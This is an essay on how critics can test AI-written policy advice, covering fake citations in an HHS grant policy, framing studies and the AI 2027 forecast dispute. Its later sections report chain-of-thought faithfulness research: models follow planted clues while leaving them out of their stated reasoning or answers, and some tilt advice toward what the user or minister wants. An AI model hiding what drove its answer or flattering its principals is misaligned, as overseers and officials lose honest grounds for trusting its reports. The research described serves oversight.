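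In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court said an agency's reasoning is unacceptable if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion. In 1981 the road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them and the agency thought that many people would simply detach the belts. All nine justices agreed that the agency should then have considered requiring airbags, an option its explanation never discussed. They could see this omission by reading the explanation alongside the old rule.

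In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court looked beyond the stated argument. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. A majority of the justices found that the evidence before Ross could support the decision, so he would have won if only the argument mattered. But emails and other records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. A different majority concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The government dropped the question that July.

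Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-to-four majority that agencies must give "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can scrutinise. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before rejected an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. His position was close to the view that only the argument matters.

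The exception is narrow, because judges normally look behind an official's stated reasons only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated motives too. The justices could look behind the stated reasons here because they had the emails. For a language model's advice, the nearest equivalent to those emails would include the official's instructions to the model, which outsiders may never see.

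### Invented citations in a health policy

A recent American case tests how well critics can assess a document without knowing how it was written. Since 2010 Congress has paid for local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, and most of the grant money must go to approaches that have proved effective. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced new grant conditions requiring every programme to include abstinence education and teach "body literacy", which it defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

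The department had cited seven articles in support of body literacy, but a lawyer for the plaintiffs could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared not to exist. The other three were not in the journals named, though other journals had published articles with similar titles. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that those articles did not support the department's claims either. One, cited on adolescents' sexual decisions, was a study of infections among adults with several partners.

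On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the policy while the case continues. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), he called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but this was an inference from the type of error, and he did not find that anyone at the department had used AI. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) reports that HHS did not respond to a request for comment from *The Washington Post*. By contrast, in *Delano v. Wright County* (2025), a Minnesota court found as a fact that AI had generated five fake case citations in a county's legal brief.

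Critics could check the references without knowing whether AI had produced them. An article that doesn't exist can't support a claim, whether a chatbot, a careless contractor or a dishonest official put it in the footnote. Suspecting AI still helped, because people rarely invent journal articles by accident, and a reader of a human draft might not think to look up every reference.

The citations were also a small part of the case, taking up a few lines of a 61-page opinion. Cooper had other grounds for thinking the policy unlawful. The department had itself written of a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide, which made it hard to see how such programmes could already have proved effective. It hadn't explained why every programme should promote abstinence, defined what it meant by "normalizing" sexual activity, or acknowledged how far it was departing from its earlier policy.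 The plaintiffs would probably have won the order even if all seven articles had been real, because their case rested mostly on ordinary criticism of the department's inferences and omissions.

At the hearing the government's lawyer offered a milder reading of the policy, in which not every programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible but refused to consider it because it came from the lawyer, not the department.

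### What a sound memo can leave out

A memo can mislead even if every line is accurate. Using the row of the tobacco table where sales are already falling by 10% a year, one adviser could tell the minister that the £1 rise would bring in an extra £70 million. Another could warn that, even with the rise, the ministry would collect £30 million less than this year. Both statements are true and come from the same calculation, but a minister who saw only the warning might well abandon the rise.

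Defenders reply that critics can find omissions, as the insurers who challenged the airbag decision did, and that human advisers also pick their evidence. *From Laboratories to Language Models*, an article in Georgetown University's security studies review, suggests that language models could help find omissions. Analysts would submit their arguments to a leading model and publish the objections it generated. If the model repeatedly produced a strong rebuttal that the analyst had ignored, readers could treat the omission as negligence.

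This might catch many omissions, but the airbag omission was easy to spot because airbags were in the rule the agency was dropping. American war planners left fire out of their damage estimates for half a century, and a language model trained on their handbooks could easily do the same.

The more basic difficulty is the effort of checking. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, gives the example of an agency lawyer who wants to know whether a proposed rule is legal. The lawyer can easily check a language model's claim that the rule fits one particular court case, but would have to redo most of the research to check that it fits every relevant precedent. Readers who want to know that a memo has left out nothing important face the same problem. Ascher advises agencies not to use a language model for work that takes as much effort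 to verify as to do.

Agencies may be able to estimate how often a model misses things even when they can't check each result. Officials have to answer the significant points in public comments on a proposed rule, and there can be thousands of comments. Ascher suggests giving a model the comments on an old rule and comparing its summary with the one the agency's staff wrote at the time. A good score would justify some trust in the model's next summary, but that trust would be based on the model's past record, so it would matter which model produced the summary.

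Ascher also wants reviewers of a draft to see the model's instructions, because models tend to produce answers that users want to hear and a leading question can bias the answer. A reviewer who knows that an official asked for "the case for a £1 rise" would expect the draft to leave out the case against it.

### Refuted reasons and unchanged decisions

Refuting a reason may not change the decision. After losing in 1943, the Securities and Exchange Commission made the same order against the same managers, this time based on its experience of company reorganisations, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

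The department also revived the teenage pregnancy policy after losing in court. Another judge, Beryl Howell, had struck down an earlier version in October 2025. She found that its details came from political preferences "contrived out of thin air", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025). The department put much of that version into the June 2026 conditions and added the requirement to teach body literacy.

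The plaintiffs won again in August but did not get their money back. The department had cancelled existing grants in June, and Cooper declined to restore them for now because he was unsure that his court had the power. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reports that members of Congress complained in late September that the department had spent only about $500,000 of the year's $101 million. In October, lawyers for one of the counties alleged that the department had hurriedly given funds to an ill-equipped contractor with links to the president, according to Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026).

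It is fair to reply that a decision can be right even if the first argument for it was wrong, and that an agency that finds a better argument should be free to use it. Critics can then test the new argument. The commission's second explanation was as open to challenge as its first, and it survived. The public needs a published reason to justify the policy, and a good justification can do that even if it comes late.

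That reply is more convincing when new reasons take effort to produce. HHS needed more than eight months to reissue its policy. An official with a language model can get a new set of reasons in a minute, which a critic may need days to refute. Ascher warns that models will probably write "weak but colorable arguments" if users steer them that way. Critics who have to answer each new set could run out of time while the official can still produce more.

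As a partial remedy, the official could have the model state which findings would reverse its recommendation before anyone criticises the tobacco memo. If raising revenue is the only aim, these should include an elasticity more negative than about −1.8, since the tax rise would then lose money. If someone later establishes such an elasticity and the recommendation doesn't change, readers will know that revenue was not the real reason, or at least not the only one. This doesn't require the model to report its own workings correctly, but somebody has to hold the official to the list.

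### One slant across thousands of memos

A human adviser's habits affect only the memos that person writes, but if thousands of officials consult the same language model, its tendencies can affect all of their memos. The resulting errors don't average out, because they push the memos in the same direction.

Suppose officials consult a model about 1,000 close decisions, and in half of them an even-handed adviser would recommend the cheaper option. The model recommends it in 60%. Since the decisions are close, the model can give respectable reasons every time, and a critic who reads one memo will find nothing wrong with it. All together, though, the cheaper option wins about 600 times and not 500. The typical variation from chance is:

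√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16

An excess of 100 is about six times the typical chance variation, so luck can't plausibly explain it. With only 100 memos, the expected excess would be 10 and the typical chance variation 5, which would raise suspicion but not rule out luck.

Human institutions have shared slants too. The war planners who ignored fire had learned from the same handbooks, and finance ministries hire many people with the same training. One model's slant may even be easier to correct, because its developer can change the model once, whereas a ministry would have to retrain hundreds of people.

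But someone has to notice the slant first. Invented citations are comparatively easy to notice because each one leaves evidence in the document. According to HealthDay, *The Washington Post* found citations to non-existent studies in a 2025 report on children's health, led by the same health secretary. Despite that publicity, faulty citations appeared in the department's grant conditions a year later. A preference for the cheaper option in close decisions leaves no such evidence in any single memo. To find it, critics would need a large collection of memos and an independent way to tell what an even-handed adviser would have recommended. They would also need to know which memos came from the same model, and people who judge each argument only on its merits have no reason to record that.

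## The case for testing language models from outside, or having them write the equations

Critics who can use the same language model as an official can ask it the official's question thousands of times and count the recommendations, without waiting for the official to release any memos. If changing one thing in the question changes the count, they learn something about what drives the advice without having to believe the reasons the model gives. Others would rather have the language model write an explicit model, which analysts can publish and anyone can rerun.

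### One question, asked 200 times

Suppose again that the official's question mentioned the minister's promise to raise tobacco duty. A critic asks the question 100 times, and the language model recommends the rise in 60 of them. The critic then deletes the sentence about the promise, asks another 100 times and gets 45. The difference is 15 percentage points, but some of it could be luck, because the software draws each token at random. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

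1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) = 13.7 percentage points

So the promise probably raised the share of recommendations by between 1 and 29 percentage points. That range barely excludes zero and is far too wide to tell a small effect from a large one. With 400 runs of each version and the same percentages, the range would narrow to between 8 and 22 points.

Critics also have to count how many changes they try. If they test 20 sentences that make no difference, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will pass this test anyway. They should therefore repeat any surprising result on fresh runs.

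The critic would know that the promise mattered even if all 200 memos discussed elasticities and never mentioned it. (A hint test also checks whether the language model reports using the clue.) But the official received only one memo. If the percentages are exact, at least 15 of the 60 memos that recommended the rise, a quarter, would not have done so without the promise, and nobody can tell whether the official's memo was one of them.

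Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. If the language model recommends the rise whenever the question mentions either the promise or a budget deficit, deleting only one of the two sentences changes nothing, so a critic who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination is impractical, since a question with 20 optional sentences has more than a million versions. The critic can instead include or omit each sentence at random in every run. With 400 runs in total, this estimates the average effect of each of the 20 sentences to within about 10 percentage points, but finding the combinations that matter would take many more runs. No design can test the effect of a fact that the critic never thought to add.

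The critic also needs access to the same system that the official used. Companies and departments often put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, and outsiders may not know them. A critic who asks the same question through a public website may therefore be testing the model with different instructions. The developer may also have updated the model since the official used it.

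### What different companies' models notice

Choosing a supplier has much the same effect as making one large change to every question a department will ask. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) compared how six commercial models identified the main concerns of a law or policy about AI, a task that policy staff might well give them. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (which makes Grok) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot (which makes Kimi). Each received the same prompt and a scoring sheet with 31 items under five headings: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each model had to score every item from 0 to 100 and justify the score.

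The models usually agreed on the main heading but differed a lot on the rest. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave antitrust 100, but gave industrial policy 2.5 and 0 respectively. For the AI provisions of an American defence act, DeepSeek gave national security 39 and both antitrust and civil rights 0, while GPT-5.2 gave safety and security 46. The researchers also built a reference program, which measures how close each passage of a law is in meaning to each item on the sheet. Its scores were much more even, with the Digital Markets Act getting 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy.

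Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models "flatten" what their own program brings out. They have stronger evidence that the models differ than that the more concentrated ones are wrong. Most of the reference program's scores fall between 40 and 65, which the researchers admit may be partly due to how such programs measure meaning. The program also detects only whether a topic comes up, so it cannot distinguish a clause that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption. Scoring a competition law at zero for industrial policy is defensible. But critics can dispute the reference program in detail, unlike the commercial models, because the team published its code and the weight of each item. Someone who thinks whistleblower protection deserves more than 10% of the safety score can change that weight.

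In the Tech Policy Press article *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), the team gave an example closer to an official's work. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described a Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems as a national security document. When the researchers gave them a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control document. Across the bills, Grok put more than 80% of its weight on a single heading over a third of the time.

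The team used only one prompt, and the article acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of training from those of system prompts or ordinary variation between runs. It argues that variation between runs is an unlikely explanation because the pattern held in a second set of 883 documents. The second set is weaker support for this than it seems, because the working paper shows results from it for only two of the six commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Both sorted the documents much as the reference program did, except that they separated safety from national security differently. Having each model score the same law 100 times would show how much of the difference comes from variation between runs.

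Other comparisons use human work as the standard. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a Chinese journal on social security, removed the policy recommendations and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones from the rest. Experts then compared these with the original recommendations. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on every dimension. The models were good at systematic policy design but weaker at controlling the cost to public funds and balancing the interests of different groups. Ten papers are too few for a reliable ranking, and developers have since replaced both models. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar check. Before mapping more than 950 AI governance documents, a team from MIT and CSET compared five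 language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

### The same facts in different words

An "80% chance of success" and a "20% chance of not succeeding" are the same fact, so advice should not depend on which one the user writes. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 240 invented decisions, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. They wrote each decision with four probabilities and three wordings, then gave the resulting 2,880 prompts to seven language models, which had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

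Switching between the positive and the negative wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but turned a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse in only 0.63%. The other changes all involved "uncertain". About 60% of all changes went from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one, and a cautious reader might do nothing on either answer. Roughly a third went from "yes" to "uncertain", which could easily stop a decision. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, changed its answer 63% of the time, and the other six models changed theirs 22% to 33% of the time.

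To see how much of this was chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test three times with three of the models. Changing the wording changed the answer 34% of the time, substantially more often than repeating the same wording did. Putting the probability into a standard form before the language model answered reduced this to 6.7%. So once someone had tested for the problem, a department could remove most of it with this simple step. However, the study tested personal decisions, and a policy question has many more places than a single probability where wording can affect the answer.

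Some kinds of rewording change a model's advice much more than others. *Framing Matters* (2026) used plain paraphrases, which change the words but keep the slant, as a baseline. Wording slanted toward particular values changed the models' decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while more vivid storytelling added almost nothing. A critic who reworded the tobacco question and saw the advice change would need to test plain paraphrases too before blaming the slant. A department also cannot rely on a good score on one version of a question. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights on law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that high accuracy on each wording did not guarantee the same answer across wordings.

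Training a language model to be more consistent may not improve its advice. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments, and it then held firmly to its verdicts when they reordered the material. Indirect, hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. A language model that recommends the duty rise 100 times out of 100 could be wrong every time, and a critic who only counted its recommendations would miss the error.

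### Having the language model write the equations

Repeated runs of a language model, even if done perfectly, don't give critics an elasticity to correct. They can get one if the model builds the calculation instead of giving the advice.

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried a partial solution. Its *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes how researchers adapted a procedure that planners use to search for good schedules or delivery routes: make a small change, keep it if the result scores better, and repeat. The prompt lists the policy's goals, its budget limits and several imaginary stakeholders. The language model judges the current draft as each stakeholder in turn and suggests improvements. It keeps the ideas that raise overall satisfaction, writes a new draft and starts again. The researchers tried this on a strategy to reduce violent crime and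 got a draft that was more detailed and better aligned with the evidence than when they simply asked for a strategy. They called it a very small pilot and considered the drafts suitable only for starting a discussion.

A critic can read RAND's list of stakeholders, add a missing one and run the procedure again, which they couldn't do with a memo. But the language model produces the satisfaction scores. No equation sets the weight of a shopkeeper's objection relative to a police chief's, so the critic can't change that weight and recalculate.

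System dynamics, the method behind World3, is a stricter test. Modellers often begin by drawing a causal loop diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the ones it affects. A plus sign means the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, had 11 language models turn written descriptions into such diagrams. The best, GPT-4.5, scored 92.9% overall. GPT-4o found every link, but when the text described two things falling together, it often marked the link with a minus instead of a plus, a mistake human students also make.

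In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) used 53 tests and accepted only exact matches. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 47. When the instructions limited the number of links, models running on company servers wrongly added links in 33% of tests, compared with 49% for models Leitch ran on a local computer. In another eight tests, the models had to add to an existing diagram without changing the rest of it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all eight, while o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, passed one.

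An unwanted arrow is a structural assumption that nobody chose, but a reviewer can at least see it and delete it. However, these tests only measure whether the diagram matches a text, not whether the text is right about the world. A causal loop diagram also contains no equations or numbers to calculate with. Newer language models would probably score higher, but even a perfect score would leave most of the modelling to do.

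Statistical estimates are closer to what a finance ministry needs. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) reports a test in which Mathematica, an American policy research company, gave language models 35 tasks using a large census survey, including population estimates and tests of whether one thing had caused another. Models that answered from reasoning alone often made errors large enough to change a decision. When they could open the data and run their own code, they got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right, and ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right. If an analysis needs ten such estimates and the errors are independent, all ten will be right 43% of the time at 92% accuracy and only 6% of the time at 75%. But outsiders can rerun the model's code, which makes errors in it much easier to find than errors in a memo.

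Less is known about whole simulations. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reviews attempts to have language models write simulations of factories and queues. It found that researchers had not set their standard of success before the runs or held back any tasks for a final test, and that most had tried only one or two cases or very small problems. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how a language model would do on a new problem. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), which covers simulations of individual people or firms, warns that a generated structure may reflect patterns in the training data rather than the system under study. It recommends treating generated code as a first draft and checking each version line by line, which takes people and time. Language models also make it easy to add parameters, and outsiders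 already had trouble exploring the 940 in CovidSim.

Some researchers instead put the language model inside the simulation, where it plays the voters or shoppers. This loses most of what the equations were supposed to provide. Modellers have a standard format for describing simulations of individuals so that others can rebuild them, and its central part sets out each person's behaviour as equations or rules. *ODD+LLM* (2026) explains that a simulation run by language models has no such equations or rules to report. A simulated voter's behaviour depends on the system prompt, the character description, the parts of the history that the software includes, a random draw and how the software interprets the reply. *ODD+LLM* proposes extra sections for recording all this, and reviews 28 such simulations to find where anyone rebuilding one would have to guess. Better records would let others repeat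 the simulation, but critics would still have no rule for the voters' behaviour that they could correct.

### Outsiders rerun the AI 2027 forecast

A recent dispute over a forecast written by people shows what critics can do with published code. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems become better than people at all intellectual work during 2027. It came with a simulation that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that a leading company's best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply. In June a critic who writes as titotal read the simulation's code and published a long attack on it.

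The simpler of its two methods relies on a measure called the time horizon. An AI system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The simulation started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months as its central estimate for the first doubling. In one version, which the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

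months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach one working month, or 167 hours. The table leaves out the part of the simulation in which AI speeds up AI research.

| Input changed | Months until the horizon is one working month |
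|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last | 34 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 42 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, every doubling takes 4.5 months | 203 |

Starting the curve 60 billion times lower delays the result by only 16 months, which titotal took as a sign that something was wrong with the curve. In December 2025 the forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that a much less capable system should also start with slower doublings, so anyone who changes the starting value should change the doubling time too. They also defended letting the curve reach infinity, on the grounds that if an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, no task is too long for it.

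The first of these replies is fair, and it applies to sensitivity analysis in general, because changing one input at a time can produce a combination that makes no sense. But it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 5% or 15%. The forecasters agreed that they hadn't developed their thinking on this enough, although they now believe they should have given accelerating growth more than a 45% chance.

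The criticism also exposed a plain mistake. The simulation assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code took a kind of average of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

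So the code had AI speeding up research much too early. The mistake came to light when titotal ran the simulation backwards, and it implied that a few years earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI.

Fixing this moved the forecast by about nine months. After the forecasters addressed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, plus a few they had found themselves, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group had offered rewards for finding errors and paid each critic $500. It still rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad, arguing that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

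People who use open code can still miss its errors. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the simulation, suspecting the accelerating curve and setting its probability to roughly zero, but missing several problems that titotal later found. The corrections also didn't show that AI would arrive later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, had moved a median forecast for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its forecasts slightly earlier again.

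### Equations written to fit a conclusion

The story in *AI 2027* kept its date when the simulation's median moved by more than two years. Lifland explained the connection between the story and the simulation in an August interview on an AI safety podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026). The group worked out its forecasts of computing power early and used them directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach each level came later and were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning", though they did influence the spacing of some events. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

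People often reach a judgement first and then build a model to see whether it holds up. This isn't dishonest, and a simulation that had pointed to 2060 would presumably have made the group hesitate. But when the judgement came first, critics who correct the equations can show that the published support for a conclusion is weaker than it looked without being able to assume that the conclusion depended on that support, just as the tariff formula's critics couldn't assume that the president would lower the rates.

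Language models make it easier to fit equations to a conclusion. An official who wants the duty rise can ask a model for a formula that supports it, reject the first three and publish the fourth. Every number in that formula may be defensible, and anyone who reruns the published calculation will get the published result.

A critic could ask the language model 100 times for a formula to forecast tobacco receipts, saying in half the runs that the minister favours the rise and in the other half that the minister opposes it. Suppose the formulas typically have an elasticity of −0.4 and sales falling by 5% a year when the minister is in favour, but −0.7 and 10% when the minister is opposed. In the tobacco formula, the first pair gives receipts of £1,024 million and the second £954 million, so one forecast is above this year's £1,000 million and the other is below it. These runs would show that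 the language model adjusts its assumptions to suit the minister. The critic could also see how much this matters, because the rise brings in an extra £54 million even with the second pair.

The department can make fitting harder by publishing three things before anyone runs the numbers: the equation, the source for each parameter and a rule such as "recommend the rise if it brings in at least £50 million". The equation then determines the recommendation, provided that nobody ran it privately first.

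### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent and how they lead to an answer. If they could find where the model represents the minister's promise, they could suppress that part while the model wrote the tobacco memo and see whether the recommendation changed. This test would be much like changing a parameter in a formula, and it wouldn't depend on the model's explanation of its recommendation.

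Researchers can trace how a language model reaches its answer for some simple questions. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The team said its method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

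Tracing how a language model wrote a two-page policy memo is far harder than tracing how it did a sum. The memo contains more than a thousand tokens, and a fact such as the promise could influence any of them by several routes, so suppressing one route may leave the others working. As of late 2026, no method fully explains why a leading language model recommended one policy over another. Interpretability is more useful for raising suspicions that a critic can then test with repeated runs.

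Looking inside a model also requires access to its weights. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because the companies don't release the weights, but they can with a model whose weights are downloadable, such as gpt-oss. If a department used such a model and kept the exact version, critics could repeat its questions and examine the network that answered them.

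## Whether a language model's stated reasons report what produced its advice

A critic who can't inspect the network or ask a question hundreds of times has to work from the reasons the model wrote. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI presented this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, as a way to interpret the model. Other researchers have measured how often the chain of thought leaves out something that changed the answer. They mostly used quiz questions, because it is easy to add something to a quiz question that influences the answer and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

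### How a hint test works

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a clue that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention using the clue.

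Anthropic compares the clue to a note that someone slips to a student before an exam. A student who relied on the note would mention it in an honest account of how they got the answer.

Some switches would have happened without the clue, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. After the clue, it moves to the suggested option in 200 cases and to one of the two remaining options in 40. Nothing pointed to those two options, so the 40 switches are probably chance, about 20 for each option. Chance should then also explain about 20 of the 200 switches to the suggested option. If 54 chains of thought mention the clue, the rates are:

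Uncorrected: 54 ÷ 200 = 27%

Corrected: 54 ÷ (200 − 20) = 30%

The correction assumes that a model changing its answer by chance is equally likely to switch to any of the other options. This is reasonable when the clue points to a wrong answer but fails when it points to the right one, because a model that got a question wrong will often get it right on a second try without the clue.

### From 25% to 90%

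When Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in its chain of thought in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the clue were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer. The clue points to fish, a wrong answer, and the model argues at length that fish is dangerous without mentioning the clue.

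Anthropic trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding tasks, hoping that it would rely more on its chain of thought and so mention more clues. The rate at which it mentioned them rose at first but never exceeded 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following clues to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the clues more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with Anthropic, doubts that the usual training rewards faithful reasoning at all, according to NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

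Later results look better. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions and six types of clue to 12 models with downloadable weights. The models switched to the answer suggested by the clue 10,276 times, and their chains of thought acknowledged the clue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. It varied a lot with the type of clue but little with the model's size.

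| What the clue told the model | Switches in which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

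The models disclosed clues that involved breaking the rules most often and social pressure least often. This is a problem for policy advice because an official's question is unlikely to contain leaked answers, but may well mention what the minister wants or what the model recommended last week.

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words such as "professor". They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as evidence that the models suppressed what they had recognised. A more mundane explanation is that final answers to quiz questions are short and give the case for one option. Either way, an official who received only the answer would usually not learn about the clue, even when the chain of thought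 mentioned it.

### Why the measurements disagree

For R1, Young's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's 39%. Young suggests three reasons: the new clues were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies used different standards to judge the chains of thought.

The standard for acknowledgement can change the results considerably. In most hint tests, another language model judges whether each chain of thought acknowledges the clue. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model, two of the methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. Results differed most for the clue about the professor's view, with acknowledgement found in 97.3% of cases by one method and 53.9% by another. The higher figure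 came from counting any phrase like "the professor believes", and the lower from counting only reasoning judged to depend on the professor's view.

Neither standard is wrong. If a chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion, includes a plan to check it and then argues for the same option, readers can't tell from the text whether the opinion decided the answer. The looser standard may be more useful to a critic of policy advice, because a bare mention of the minister's promise is enough reason to ask the question again without it.

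A 2026 replication of Anthropic's test covered thirty models, including ten versions of Claude. Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used the test's clues any more, which would have made the test pointless. The replication found that every Claude model still followed some of them, though less often when the clue was wrong. People designed the experiments and an automated system ran them, and the author was about 85% confident in the replication's basic conclusions.

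An attempt to replicate Anthropic's results did not reproduce the R1 figures. R1 followed wrong clues far less often than Anthropic had reported, and the author could not find out why. With a recent Claude model as judge, R1's chains of thought also looked much more faithful than the published 39%. With Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the same period as the original study, the result was close to the published figure. Much of the apparent difference between 39% and 75% may therefore come from the choice of judge.

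The replication's most important finding for policy advice is that all thirty models mentioned clues pointing to the right answer less often than clues pointing to a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model sometimes corrects itself on a second try without using the clue. Suppose a model switches from a wrong answer to the right one on 60 questions after seeing a correct clue, and mentions the clue on 18 of them, or 30%. If it would have got 15 of the 60 right on a second try anyway, the clue changed only 45 answers, and the rate is 18 ÷ 45, or 40%. The author dealt with this by asking each question several more times without the clue and dropping any that the model ever got right. This reduced the median gap to 19 points, but every model still had a gap.

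Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful clue in 94.6% of cases but a helpful one in fewer than 2%. It also rechecked its answers less often when given helpful clues, which suggests that it was relying on those clues.

A likely explanation is that a model can write a good argument for a correct answer, so no conflict between its reasoning and the clue draws attention to the clue. If so, policy advice is closer to the case with the correct clue, because the option a minister prefers usually has respectable arguments behind it, and a model nudged towards that option can easily find them.

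### When the judge sees only a summary

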